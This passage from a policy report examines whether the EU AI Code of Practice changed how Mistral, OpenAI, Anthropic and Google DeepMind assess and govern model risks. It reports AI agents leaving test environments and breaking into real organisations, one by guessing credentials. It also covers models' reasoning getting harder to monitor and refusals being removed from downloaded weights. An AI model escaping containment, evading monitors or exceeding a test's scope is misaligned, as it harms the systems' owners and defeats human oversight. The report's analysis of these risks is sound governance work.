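That defence became much weaker when Mistral opened the preview of Large 4 on 6 October. Mistral says the model ranks among the top five on a cyber index from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. In one of the index's tests, a model must reproduce a real vulnerability in open-source software and then patch it. Large 4 scored 82% on this test, the highest of any model.

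Mistral acknowledges that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored close to zero on the same test because they refused to do it. The test therefore measures willingness as well as skill, so Large 4's result doesn't show that it is the most capable model at hacking.

Mistral also reports that Large 4 solved 93% of Cybench, a set of 40 exercises from security competitions. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 had already scored 96% on 35 of these exercises, according to the Future of Life Institute, and Anthropic considered tests of this kind nearly saturated. On this evidence, Large 4 is roughly level with a leading lab's model from earlier in 2026, though the two models may have been allowed different numbers of attempts. Large 4 is still far better at hacking than Nova 2.0 Lite, which Amazon publicly compared with a cyber threshold.

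Mistral presents the lack of refusals as an advantage for defenders. Security teams often have to prove that a flaw is real before they can fix it, and the filters on closed models can block that step. Attackers increasingly jailbreak those models, tricking them into ignoring their restrictions, so a refusal may stop an honest security team but not a determined criminal. Mistral adds that losing access to a model during an incident can itself be a serious security risk.

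The worry about losing access is realistic. In early June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic not to let any foreign national use Mythos, its most advanced model, and Anthropic took the model offline, according to AFP. The government lifted the ban at the end of the month. A European security team that depended on Mythos would have lost it for weeks, but nobody could have switched off a model that the team had downloaded and was running on its own servers.

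The argument about refusals is weaker, because a company can give trusted defenders a less restricted model and keep the filters on for everyone else. In April Anthropic gave only a handful of organisations access to Mythos, to give them time to fix thousands of flaws before attackers could use them. In October Mistral similarly offered "cybersecurity leaders, vetted partners, and state authorities" the same model as the public preview, but with less moderation and expanded cyber capabilities.

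This arrangement could last only until Mistral released the parameters. By 29 October anyone could download Large 4 and run it on their own computers, according to Euronews' *Mistral releases latest AI model for download* (2026). Mistral's argument holds only if defenders gain more from that access than attackers do. This may be true if companies patch their software quickly, but it is less likely for hospitals or small firms that take months to install an update, because an attacker needs only one unpatched flaw.

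### The red-teaming

Mistral announced that its partners and the state authorities would red-team Large 4 in realistic settings until the company released the model's parameters. This is the best public evidence that Mistral's conduct has changed since it signed the Code, because it had published nothing about outside testing of Large 3.

The plan also resembles a requirement in the safety chapter. According to the Future of Life Institute, signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test their models, unless they can't find any after reasonable efforts or the model is similarly safe to an earlier one. They must also give the evaluators enough time and access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards. Giving testers a less moderated model fits the access requirement well.

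There are reasons to be cautious about the red-teaming of Large 4. A cybersecurity company that tests the model may also want to buy it, in which case the red-teaming is also a sales demonstration. The testers also seem to come mostly from cybersecurity, which covers only one of the four compulsory risks. A specialist in network attacks might not notice that a model gives good advice on growing a dangerous virus.

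Mistral also announced the red-teaming in the same paragraph in which it promised to release the parameters by the end of October. Under the Code, a signatory may proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable. Mistral could have postponed the release after a bad result, but announcing a date before the results were in would have made that more embarrassing. A published account of what the testers found and what Mistral changed as a result would be much better evidence than the announcement.

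It's also unclear how much credit the Code deserves. Governments had become more alarmed about AI and cyberattacks after Mythos, and Mistral was trying to sell Large 4 to security teams. Either would have been a good reason for Mistral to involve state authorities and cybersecurity companies.

### Safeguards after a download

Many of the usual safeguards depend on the company running the model on its own servers, where it can add filters, watch for suspicious requests and ban users. Someone who downloads the model can run it without any of these. The table compares the two situations.

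| Task | On the company's own servers | After a download |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | Training, plus filters the company controls | Training only, which users can undo |
| Controlling who uses the model | Accounts and identity checks | No reliable method |
| Detecting misuse | Logs of requests and answers | News, research and reports from users |
| Responding to an incident | Change filters, ban users or withdraw the model | Publish a fix; old copies remain in use |
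| Protecting the parameters from theft | For as long as they are secret | Only until release |

The safety chapter also applies to open-weight models, but these differences make the decision before release more important. Suppose Large 4 refused 95% of requests for help with attacking a power grid. On Mistral's servers, that would be a useful first barrier, but an attacker with a downloaded copy could train it on examples of compliance until it stopped refusing. The refusal rate would then be a very poor measure of the risk, and Mistral would have to judge whether the model was acceptable without that barrier.

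The less moderated version that Mistral gave its partners is therefore probably a better guide to the download's risk than the public preview. Mistral calls the two versions the same model, which suggests that part of the moderation is outside the model's parameters. If so, the download may lack that part even before anyone modifies it.

Customers' own controls deal with accidents and with misuse by their users. A bank that runs Large 4, for example, has good reason to stop it from leaking account details, and may know better than Mistral which filters it needs. But most of the safety chapter's cyber offence risk comes from people who won't install controls, such as criminals who download the same model and have no reason to add filters.

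Monitoring is harder but possible. Signatories promise to look for serious incidents in media reports, research papers and incident databases, and to give downstream developers and users a clear way to report them. The Code also gives bug bounties as an example of monitoring after release. Mistral can do all of this for Large 4 without seeing users' requests, though it will presumably hear about some incidents late and miss others.

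Security duties are lighter for open-weight models. Mistral had to protect Large 4's weights during the preview, unless the exemption for models less capable than an existing open model applied. It may have applied, because several Chinese open models had beaten Large 4 in general tests. After the release, the weights were public, so theft was no longer a risk.

Mistral could also point to those Chinese models to argue that Large 4 adds little risk. It weakens that argument by calling Large 4 state-of-the-art among open models for cybersecurity. But on the Artificial Analysis cyber index, Mistral claims a wide lead only over open models from outside China, which implies that at least one Chinese model comes close or does better. The AI Office's strict position on marginal risk would still make the argument hard to win.

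### What Mistral may have filed in confidence

The index's evidence stops four months before the preview of Large 4, so it doesn't show whether Mistral has since published a Framework, a summary of a Model Report or a statement that it notified the Commission of a systemic-risk model. Mistral may also have given the AI Office a Framework, a Model Report and a notification without saying so publicly. All three were due by the autumn if Large 4 passed the compute threshold.

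Mistral's handling of those documents matters more to the Code's record than the company's July grade. If Mistral filed a serious Framework on time, the Code achieved with one model what the Seoul commitments hadn't in two years. No other later adopter could provide such a clear example. If Mistral filed a thin document, missed the deadline or persuaded the Commission that Large 4 poses no systemic risk, the Code has so far had little effect on the company it could have changed most.

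Mistral also has a weaker case for secrecy than a company with closed models. It must publish a summary if one is necessary to deal with the risks, and Mistral told AFP that its customers can build their own safety controls. They can't do that well unless they know what Large 4 can do once its refusals are removed.

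## What changed at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Since July 2025, the leading labs have changed their published documents at least as much as the later adopters have. Anthropic and OpenAI each published a separate document on their legal duties, and Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its policy. Decisions that any of them made differently because of the Code are much harder to find. Over the same period, Anthropic also gave up its promise to pause development if its safeguards fell behind.

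### What companies had already promised

Much of what the Code asks for already had some precedent in the industry. In their Oxford comparison, Stelling and colleagues searched more than a dozen companies' frontier safety policies, model cards and similar public documents for passages relevant to each measure under the 16 safety commitments in the Code's third draft. For most measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies.

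However, a passage can be relevant to a measure without satisfying it. For example, a company's statement that it might consult outside experts would be relevant to a measure on external evaluation, but it wouldn't meet a requirement to have one. Stelling and colleagues state that their comparison doesn't indicate legal compliance. The five companies also don't necessarily include the leading labs, because Amazon, Microsoft and Meta were in the sample.

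The remaining measures presumably had less precedent. The Code's influence should be easiest to see in the practices that Campos, who also worked on the comparison, considered rare (risk scenarios, probability estimates and divided responsibility for risk) and in the handling of harmful manipulation.

The comparison came out on 11 July 2025, a day after the final Code, so the draft it describes was already out of date. It also covers only what companies wrote, which may differ from what they did. It is still a useful record of where they started.

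| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy in July 2025 | Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 | Frontier Safety Framework 2.0 |
| Public documents by July 2026 | Preparedness Framework and Frontier Governance Framework | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 and Frontier Compliance Framework | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 |
| Harmful manipulation | Named as a risk, without tiers | No threshold in the Responsible Scaling Policy | Exploratory threshold |
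| Does the company link its changes to the Code? | Yes | Yes, for its compliance framework | Not when it announced them |

### OpenAI's document for regulators

OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), published two days before the Commission's enforcement powers began, describes how the company's work fits the Code. Most of it covers existing practices. OpenAI says that for years it has tested models before release, published system cards and brought in outside experts, and that its Preparedness Framework dates from 2023. The main new item is the Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how OpenAI's practices align with the Code and other laws.

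OpenAI doesn't give an example of an evaluation, safeguard or release date that it changed because of the Code. Its most detailed example is a programme that gives trusted security teams access to its cyber models, but it links that programme to a separate Commission action plan. Its account isn't neutral evidence, because companies like to say that they were ahead of the rules. But OpenAI also had a good reason to show regulators that it had responded, so it would presumably have mentioned a changed decision if it had one.

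OpenAI describes its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, as the public summary of the Safety and Security Framework that the Code requires. The document also serves as the company's framework under California's frontier AI law. It covers all four of the Code's compulsory risks, and some of its definitions follow the Code almost word for word.

The clearest sign of the Code's influence is that OpenAI again lists manipulation as a systemic risk, in a document written for regulators. OpenAI had dropped it from the Preparedness Framework's risk categories a little over a year earlier, in April 2025, according to critics cited by Marchetti (2026) in *OpenAI Publishes Frontier Governance Framework Aligning with California and EU AI Regulations*. METR's December 2025 survey, which no longer listed persuasion for OpenAI, fits this account.

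OpenAI hasn't worked out what to do about manipulation, however. For each of the other three compulsory risks, it sets three tiers and estimates the probability and severity of harm. For manipulation, it gives no estimates and describes no tiers, writing only that "this risk tier is subject to further research". Microsoft's public framework has a similar gap.

OpenAI argues that monitoring after release is often a better defence against influence operations than testing before it. This argument has some merit, because the harm depends on how many accounts an operation runs and whom it reaches, which a test of single conversations can't show. But monitoring only catches an operation after it has started, and the Code requires a measurable risk tier even if OpenAI is right.

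The tiers for loss of control are more developed. At the second tier, a model roughly matches a human expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection, even when people monitor its written reasoning. At the third, it outperforms the best experts and monitoring can't rule out that it is escaping human control. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory too, except where they concern AI improving itself. The public summary also omits the safeguards required at each tier, which the Code requires a Framework to include.

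The document is weaker on external evaluation. OpenAI writes that it "may" seek input from independent evaluators, while the Code requires independent evaluation unless an exception applies.

OpenAI Ireland Limited, which provides OpenAI's systemic-risk models in the EU, is responsible for complying with the Code, and its board oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. This gives the AI Office a board to hold responsible, but it is less clear whether a subsidiary's directors could stop a release that the parent company wanted.

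### Anthropic's two sets of rules

When Anthropic announced that it would sign the Code, it wrote that the mandatory frameworks "build upon" its Responsible Scaling Policy. It nevertheless wrote a separate document for its legal duties, rather than sending the AI Office a slightly expanded version of the policy.

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, less than two weeks before California's SB 53 took effect. Anthropic said in its announcement that the law requires developers to publish such a framework. The framework covers risks including cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, and loss of control, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025).

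On its page about voluntary commitments, Anthropic says the compliance framework also serves "other regulatory requirements". In February 2026, when it explained the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2026) named the EU's codes of practice among the requirements it addresses through public documents such as this framework. The Code is therefore one reason the framework exists, but California's deadline best explains its timing.

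Reading only the Responsible Scaling Policy would make the Code's effect look smaller than it was. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the July version, has thresholds for four dangers:

- models that help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapons;
- models that can replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones;
- misaligned models (models with goals their developers didn't intend) that could commit sabotage in high-stakes settings;
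- models that could automate research in fields such as AI.

Manipulation and cyber offence are not on the list. Anthropic says it wants to keep the policy focused on the catastrophic risks it considers most important, and will cover any further legal requirements in separate documents.

Anthropic also revises the policy often for its own reasons. METR's *Published company policies* lists four versions from September 2023 to May 2025 and five from February to July 2026. A new version published after the Code is therefore very weak evidence that the Code caused the revision.

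The most substantial addition in version 3 is the Risk Report, which Anthropic promises to publish every three to six months. Like the Code's Model Report, it includes evaluation results, safeguards and a justification for going ahead. But it covers many models together and doesn't have to come out with each release, so it couldn't replace a Model Report. Anthropic traces the idea to a report it wrote in May 2025, two months before the Code was final.

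Risk Reports also cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally, including any that do large-scale research with full autonomy. If Anthropic decides between reports that such a model is significantly riskier than those it has already publicly analysed, it will publish an analysis within 30 days. Papadatos reads the Code as not covering models that a company uses only internally. This part of version 3 therefore goes beyond the Code, and may matter more than anything Anthropic added to comply with it.

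Anthropic now also promises an outside review of any Risk Report that covers a model that has reached the threshold for automated AI research, if the public version leaves out information needed to judge the risk. The reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and it publishes its findings. Anthropic wrote in February that its models didn't yet require such a review, though it was already running pilots.

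### Google DeepMind and the Code's vocabulary

In July 2025, Google DeepMind's policy was version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework. It covered misuse and deceptive alignment (a model hiding its real goals), according to *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI governance documents. Version 3.0 followed on 22 September, about ten weeks after the Code. It added harmful manipulation and extended safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that can greatly accelerate AI research.

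*Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) attributes version 3.0 of the framework to work with outside experts, lessons from earlier versions and evolving best practice. It connects the manipulation threshold to Google DeepMind's own research on manipulation. Neither it nor version 3.0 mentions the Code.

The wording of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) suggests that the company had the Code in mind. The framework's risk assessment goes from identification to analysis to "acceptance determination", like Commitments 2 to 4 of the Code. It refers to "model independent information" and "post-market monitoring", which also appear in Commitment 3, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*. Google DeepMind also promises to check every year whether the framework is adequate and whether the company has followed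 it, as the Code requires.

Google had little reason to credit the Code. In *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, Google warned that the Act and the Code could slow AI development in Europe, and objected to requirements that might expose trade secrets. The Code probably shaped how the new version of Google DeepMind's safety framework describes risk assessment. It's less clear whether the company would have left out manipulation without the Code, since it was already studying the subject.

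Unlike OpenAI and Microsoft, Google DeepMind has published a threshold for manipulation. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, in ways that could reasonably result in severe harm. Google DeepMind calls the threshold exploratory, and applying words like "substantially" requires a lot of judgement.

But Google DeepMind has also done some of the testing that would make such a threshold usable. When version 3.0 came out, it told Axios that it had developed new evaluations for manipulation (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). Google DeepMind (2026) then described a study in which researchers recorded participants' attitudes and randomly assigned them to use no AI, talk to a model with explicit steering, or talk to a model without it. Afterwards, the researchers measured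 participants' attitudes again, along with their behaviour.

The study measured both how well manipulation worked and how likely the model was to attempt it. These can differ, because a model might be very persuasive when told to manipulate someone but rarely do it otherwise. None of the other companies compared here has published anything as close to what the Code requires for this risk. This doesn't show that the Code prompted the study, but it is evidence that the company has acted on the risk as well as written about it.

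Google DeepMind revised the framework again in April 2026. In version 3.0, the levels for models that might escape human control were "illustrative only" and had no criteria for when the risk was acceptable. Version 3.1 adds a level for models with enough stealth and awareness of their situation to undermine human control. Reaching that level triggers an assessment and mitigations, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis by an AI governance researcher at GovAI. The researcher approves of the earlier warning but finds the new level's definition vague and doesn't know which tests Google would use.

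The same analysis criticises the new governance section because Google states that it has allocated responsibilities for risk but doesn't name who is responsible for which decisions or who can block a release. Commitment 8 requires a clear allocation of these responsibilities. Google may have given the AI Office more detail, especially since the company has no separate public compliance framework.

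### What only the AI Office receives

The leading labs were already publishing safety test results in system cards or model cards. The Code mainly adds a more complete report to a regulator with the power to ask questions about it. The public can't tell how much the reports have improved.

OpenAI's framework gives some idea of their contents. OpenAI says it documents why each model's risks are acceptable and what would invalidate that justification. Suppose it considered a cyber risk acceptable because its filters blocked nearly all requests for working exploits. If a researcher then found an easy way around the filters, the AI Office could point to OpenAI's own reasoning and ask for a new assessment. An outsider who had seen only the system card would find that argument harder to make.

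OpenAI's probability estimates may be another example. OpenAI now says publicly that it makes these estimates for three risks, but it doesn't publish the numbers, which may be in its Model Reports.

OpenAI also says it won't consider a six-monthly update necessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer".

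### The promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, set capability levels and the safeguards each one required. The company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, dropped this pledge.

Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It still promises to delay, but only if it has or is about to have a model that can automate AI research, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. The delay would last until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic would also "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

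Anthropic gives three reasons for the change. The first is that its capability levels turned out to be ambiguous. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't argue that the risk is low, but those tests don't show that the risk is high either. The second is that governments have moved slowly and now prioritise competitiveness. The third is that a single company may be unable to provide the strongest safeguards. Anthropic cites the research organisation RAND's finding that security against the most capable states is "currently not possible".

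The ambiguity doesn't by itself justify dropping the pledge. Anthropic had applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution in uncertain cases, and it says this was feasible and not too burdensome. The main argument for dropping the pledge is that if a careful company stops while its competitors continue, the least careful companies set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an Anthropic executive making the same point to TIME. But Anthropic concedes that this situation hasn't arisen yet, so it withdrew the pledge before it had to choose between keeping it and falling behind.

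People disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post on the Effective Altruism Forum by someone at Anthropic, points out that the company could always revise the policy, and had warned in earlier versions that it might do so if competitors didn't make similar commitments. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its word, and that some now consider such promises worthless. The earlier warning weakens the charge that Anthropic broke a promise, but it also means the original pledge was less firm than it sounded.

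The Code requires part of what Anthropic dropped. Under Commitment 4, what the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) calls "go/no-go decisions" depend on whether the risks are acceptable. The text has no exception for a company whose rivals are less careful, so a signatory that finds a covered model's risks unacceptable can't go ahead just because it would otherwise fall behind.

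But companies still set their own criteria for what is acceptable. Anthropic's old policy was more specific because it described in advance the safeguards that certain models needed.

The most likely conflict is over marginal risk. Anthropic allows itself to justify going ahead partly by arguing that its models add relatively little to the risk from everyone else's. If it uses this argument when the industry's overall risk is high, Anthropic must publish an analysis of its competitors and describe what it has done to warn the public. If the argument is a major factor in the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust (a separate body that helps oversee the company) must both approve. Even with both approvals, the argument could conflict with the AI Office's strict position on marginal risk.

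Google DeepMind makes similar allowances. Under version 3.0 of its framework, it may consider whether other public models are equally capable and have weaker safeguards, in which case its own release probably adds little risk. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has no such clause. OpenAI says it won't deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels unless it adds safeguards that reduce them enough.

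The Code didn't stop Anthropic from weakening its Responsible Scaling Policy about half a year after signing. It may have made this easier, because a company with a separate document for regulators can change its voluntary policy without changing that document. On the other hand, Anthropic's board can rewrite the policy but not the Code, and a lab that withdrew from the Code would still have the duties in Article 55 of the Act. The Code could therefore matter at a leading lab by making existing practices harder to abandon, even if it added no new ones.

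### Small changes at labs with more dangerous models

The argument that the stakes are higher at the leading labs can be written as a formula:

risk avoided = original risk × share of the risk removed

If a leading lab's models carry 20 times the risk of a later adopter's, the Code achieves as much by removing 5% of the lab's risk as by removing all of the later adopter's. The figure of 20 is invented, but the hacking results for Amazon's Nova 2.0 Lite and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 suggest that the gap in capabilities can be very large.

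This argument only works if the change affects what the lab does. Adding a definition of manipulation to a policy removes no risk if the lab neither tests for manipulation nor holds back models because of it. OpenAI's tiers for loss of control would matter much more if they restricted releases. OpenAI has already reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning became harder to monitor, and the second tier includes the ability to evade such monitoring. But that tier is exploratory and has no public safeguards, so it's hard to say what would happen if a model reached it.

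The strictest reading of Commitment 4 could have the largest effect. If the AI Office rejected a marginal-risk argument for a lab's most capable model, the lab might have to delay the model or add safeguards it had considered too expensive. That decision could easily matter more than a complete new framework at IBM.

There are two reasons to be cautious about this conclusion. The leading labs already had filters, security teams and outside testers, so they had probably made the easiest improvements. A company starting from nothing can remove a larger share of its risk with ordinary measures. Mistral's Large 4 also poses more risk than its capabilities alone suggest, because anyone can download it and remove its safeguards.

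Changes at the leading labs can also affect what the Code requires of later adopters. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) often requires signatories to adopt at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. If the AI Office came to regard Google DeepMind's manipulation experiments as the state of the art, Mistral might have to run something similar for its next model.

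## Other causes of change, and what enforcement has shown

Several companies changed what they published or tested after July 2025, but the Code was only one of the pressures on them. They had made promises at Seoul, and the AI Act applied whether or not they signed the Code. California and New York passed laws on the same subject, customers made demands, and in the summer of 2026 AI models broke into other companies' systems. The change easiest to credit to the Code is that company policies began to cover harmful manipulation, which happened at leading labs as well as at Microsoft. On the public record, enforcement has so far centred on OpenAI and Anthropic.

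### Which rules reach which company

California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish a frontier AI framework, much like the one described in the Code's safety chapter. New York's RAISE Act is similar, and lawmakers amended it in 2026 to bring it closer to California's law. Both state laws cover fewer models than the AI Act because their compute threshold is ten times higher.

| Instrument | Compute threshold | Revenue threshold | Dates |
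|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | None | None | Agreed May 2024; frameworks due by the Paris summit of February 2025 |
| AI Act, systemic-risk duties | 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the Commission | None | Duties from August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | More than $500 million a year | Signed September 2025; in force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | More than $500 million a year | Signed December 2025; takes effect January 2027 |

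Under SB 53, a company with a model trained on more than 10^26 FLOP but with revenue below the law's threshold doesn't need a safety framework, though it must publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about serious incidents. The revenue figure includes affiliates, so a large company can't avoid the framework requirement by training its models in a small subsidiary.

The next table applies these thresholds to the five later adopters, all of which signed the Code. It uses the compute estimates for Mistral, IBM and Aleph Alpha.

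| Company | Seoul commitments | AI Act's systemic-risk duties | SB 53, and the RAISE Act from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Yes | Possibly | Possibly; enough revenue, compute unknown |
| Microsoft | Yes | Possibly | Possibly; enough revenue, compute unknown |
| IBM | Yes | Probably not | Almost certainly not; too little compute |
| Mistral | Yes | Probably yes | Probably not; too little compute |
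| Aleph Alpha | No | Probably not | Almost certainly not; too little compute |

The European and American rules have different thresholds, which helps to separate their effects. Suppose two companies publish their first frameworks in the same month. One has billions in revenue and a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, so it may have been responding to the European rules, California's law or both. The other's largest model took 3 × 10^25 FLOP, so California's law didn't require anything of it and the European rules are a more likely explanation, although it may also have been keeping an old promise or copying its competitors.

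Mistral seems to be a company of the second kind. At the rate assumed earlier, its 3,800 chips would need about ten months to reach the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP. To reach it in the time Mistral spent training Large 4, each chip would have had to run at nearly four times that rate. Large 4 may or may not have passed 10^25 FLOP, but it very probably stayed below 10^26, in which case Mistral's revenue doesn't matter.

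Mistral hasn't published a Safety and Security Framework. If it did, that would be unusually good evidence for a European effect. The Seoul commitments would still be a possible cause, but Mistral had ignored that promise for two years. Its one visible change is the outside red-teaming of Large 4. Neither American law required this, but Mistral also had commercial reasons for it.

### Changes that American law doesn't explain

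For Amazon and Microsoft, which may be covered by both sets of rules, the contents of a document are more informative than its existence.

SB 53 is about catastrophic risk, which it defines as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. This list more or less includes loss of control but not harmful manipulation.

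Microsoft added loss of control and harmful manipulation to its policy in February 2026. California's law could easily explain loss of control, but neither that law nor Microsoft's earlier policy explains manipulation. The AI Act isn't a full explanation either, because Article 55 requires providers to assess systemic risks only in general terms, while the Code specifically requires them to assess harmful manipulation and supplies the definition that Microsoft nearly copied. The same reasoning applies to OpenAI, which dropped manipulation from its main policy but later included it in a document written for regulators. It applies less well to Google DeepMind, which was already researching manipulation.

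Microsoft's wider screening rule is a second case. Microsoft lowered its cutoff from 10^26 FLOP to 10^25. Both American laws later adopted 10^26 as their threshold, so on their own they would have left Microsoft's cutoff roughly where it was, and the drop must come from Europe. But the 10^25 figure is in the EU AI Act itself, so Microsoft would have had the same reason to lower its cutoff without the Code.

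The public documents offer little evidence beyond these two cases. The cases suggest that the Act determined which models companies had to write about, and that the Code determined what they wrote about one risk. Neither case shows that Microsoft tested a model it would not have tested otherwise.

### What the dates rule out

Amazon and Microsoft published their first policies in February 2025, five months before the final Code, so its final wording can't have caused them.

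Amazon and Microsoft could have been anticipating the Code, since its first two drafts were already public. But both drafts listed manipulation as a systemic risk, and neither company covered it. A company writing with the Code in mind would probably have included manipulation, or at least explained the omission.

The Seoul commitments fit the dates much better. Companies had promised to publish by the Paris summit, which took place that same month, and Amazon's evaluation reports attribute its duties to the promises made in Paris. METR listed as many companies with a policy in March 2025, the month after the summit, as it did in December. Judging by public documents, the voluntary deadline did more to get first policies written than the Code did in its first five months, although it did not get Mistral or IBM to write one.

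The timing test is much better for excluding a cause than for confirming one, and later policy changes are harder to interpret because several possible causes overlapped. By the time Microsoft revised its policy, the Code was seven months old, SB 53 had been in force for a month and New York's governor had signed the RAISE Act. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework five months after SB 53 took effect and about two months before the Commission could issue fines. That timing fits the EU rules slightly better than SB 53, but OpenAI wrote the document for both jurisdictions.

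### Customers and incidents

Businesses that build products on a model want to know how it behaves, what data went into it and whether its developer will still be compliant next year. IBM and Aleph Alpha sell mainly to companies and public bodies, so this demand could explain better documentation there about as well as the Code's transparency chapter does. But customers don't always push for more caution. Mistral advertises Large 4 to security teams partly on the grounds that it refuses fewer requests.

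The incidents of 2026 are a stronger alternative explanation for any changes after the spring. In mid-July an autonomous agent running on two OpenAI models left its closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises*. Two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three organisations during tests. In September Google reported that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies after guessing credentials it treated as within the scope of the test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

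Some of the largest promises of the year followed these events. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to slow down and committed his company to having third-party evaluators work inside it. Days earlier, according to Martino Lena, Anthropic had declined to give the UK's AI Security Institute access to its Mythos 5.1 model before release. The Code had already been calling for independent external evaluation for a year. If it was the main reason for Anthropic's promise, it is odd that the promise came so late and so soon after the incidents.

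Mistral announced its red-teaming after both the summer's attacks and the start of enforcement, so the dates cannot show whether the incidents or the Code caused it. Mistral could settle the question by showing that it had planned the testing before the alarm over Mythos, or by publishing the part of its Framework that required the testing.

### Meta and xAI

Meta refused to sign the Code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Between the December 2025 and July 2026 editions of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. These changes are the opposite of what one would expect if signing made a company much safer.

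But the two companies also differ in other ways, and signing the Code barely changes the duties in question. Both companies have the Article 55 duties for any systemic-risk model they sell in the EU, and both had made the Seoul commitments and published a policy before the Code was final. Comparing them can show at most the added effect of signing. That effect could even be negative, because the Commission told non-signatories to expect more requests for information, which gives Meta a reason to have its documents in order.

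Companies also chose whether to sign. Campos had expected xAI to do as little as it could, and a company like that may sign because signing takes little effort. xAI's later fall in score would then reflect the kind of company it was. Estimating the signature's effect would require knowing how xAI would have scored without it.

Both editions of the index came out after xAI signed, so neither rank shows how it did before signing. Ranks also depend on what other companies do, so a company can drop several places without changing anything. The comparison shows little more than that a company can sign the safety chapter and still do badly in an outside assessment, as Mistral's last place also shows.

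### What the Commission can do

Before August 2026 the AI Office could only talk to companies. It received information from them and held "technical compliance dialogues", in which its staff go through a company's risk practices and ask for improvements. The European Commission says that most of the relevant providers had signed the Code and were implementing it, but doesn't say how well.

The Commission's new powers allow it to require documents and information under Article 91 of the Act, evaluate a model itself under Article 92, and require a company to reduce a risk, restrict a model or withdraw it from the market under Article 93. Fines are capped at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit therefore applies to companies with turnover below €500 million, and could be a very large share of a small company's income. For Amazon or Microsoft, 3%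 would be billions of euros.

The Commission says that it still prefers the dialogues and that the AI Office will use its powers when dialogue isn't enough. This makes its record hard to judge from outside, because until the Commission escalates, the public can't tell whether a company fixed its Framework after a meeting or ignored the advice it was given.

Other researchers and civil-society groups wanted a firmer start, and before August they asked the Commission to use its powers "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind that appeal, said that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). She also thought regulators should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. If the Commission follows that advice, most later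 adopters will face little enforcement.

### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, one set on safety and security and the other on copyright and training data. (Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, but the press had reported them three days before that.)

In its questions on safety, the Commission asked how companies protect their models from theft, including by an AI, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. It also asked what access outside evaluators get, what companies do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release. Company policies tend to be vague on all of these subjects.

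Technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen told journalists that the Commission had also sent the companies guidance on how an external evaluation should be done (TVN24, *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*). This guidance could matter more than the questions because it narrows what companies such as Microsoft can count as an outside review.

The copyright set went to developers that hadn't published the required summary of training data or hadn't answered informal enquiries. Companies that had already cooperated could expect not to receive it.

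Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers, writes that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". Euractiv reports that companies are legally obliged to answer, but that the Commission would respond to silence with another request and could fine a company only after that.

Accounts differ on how many companies received questions. Euractiv and Mondaq report more than 30 recipients for the copyright questions alone. Virkkunen later said that about ten companies received the safety questions and about 20 received the copyright questions, which better fits the Commission's total of just over 30.

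### Has a later adopter been questioned?

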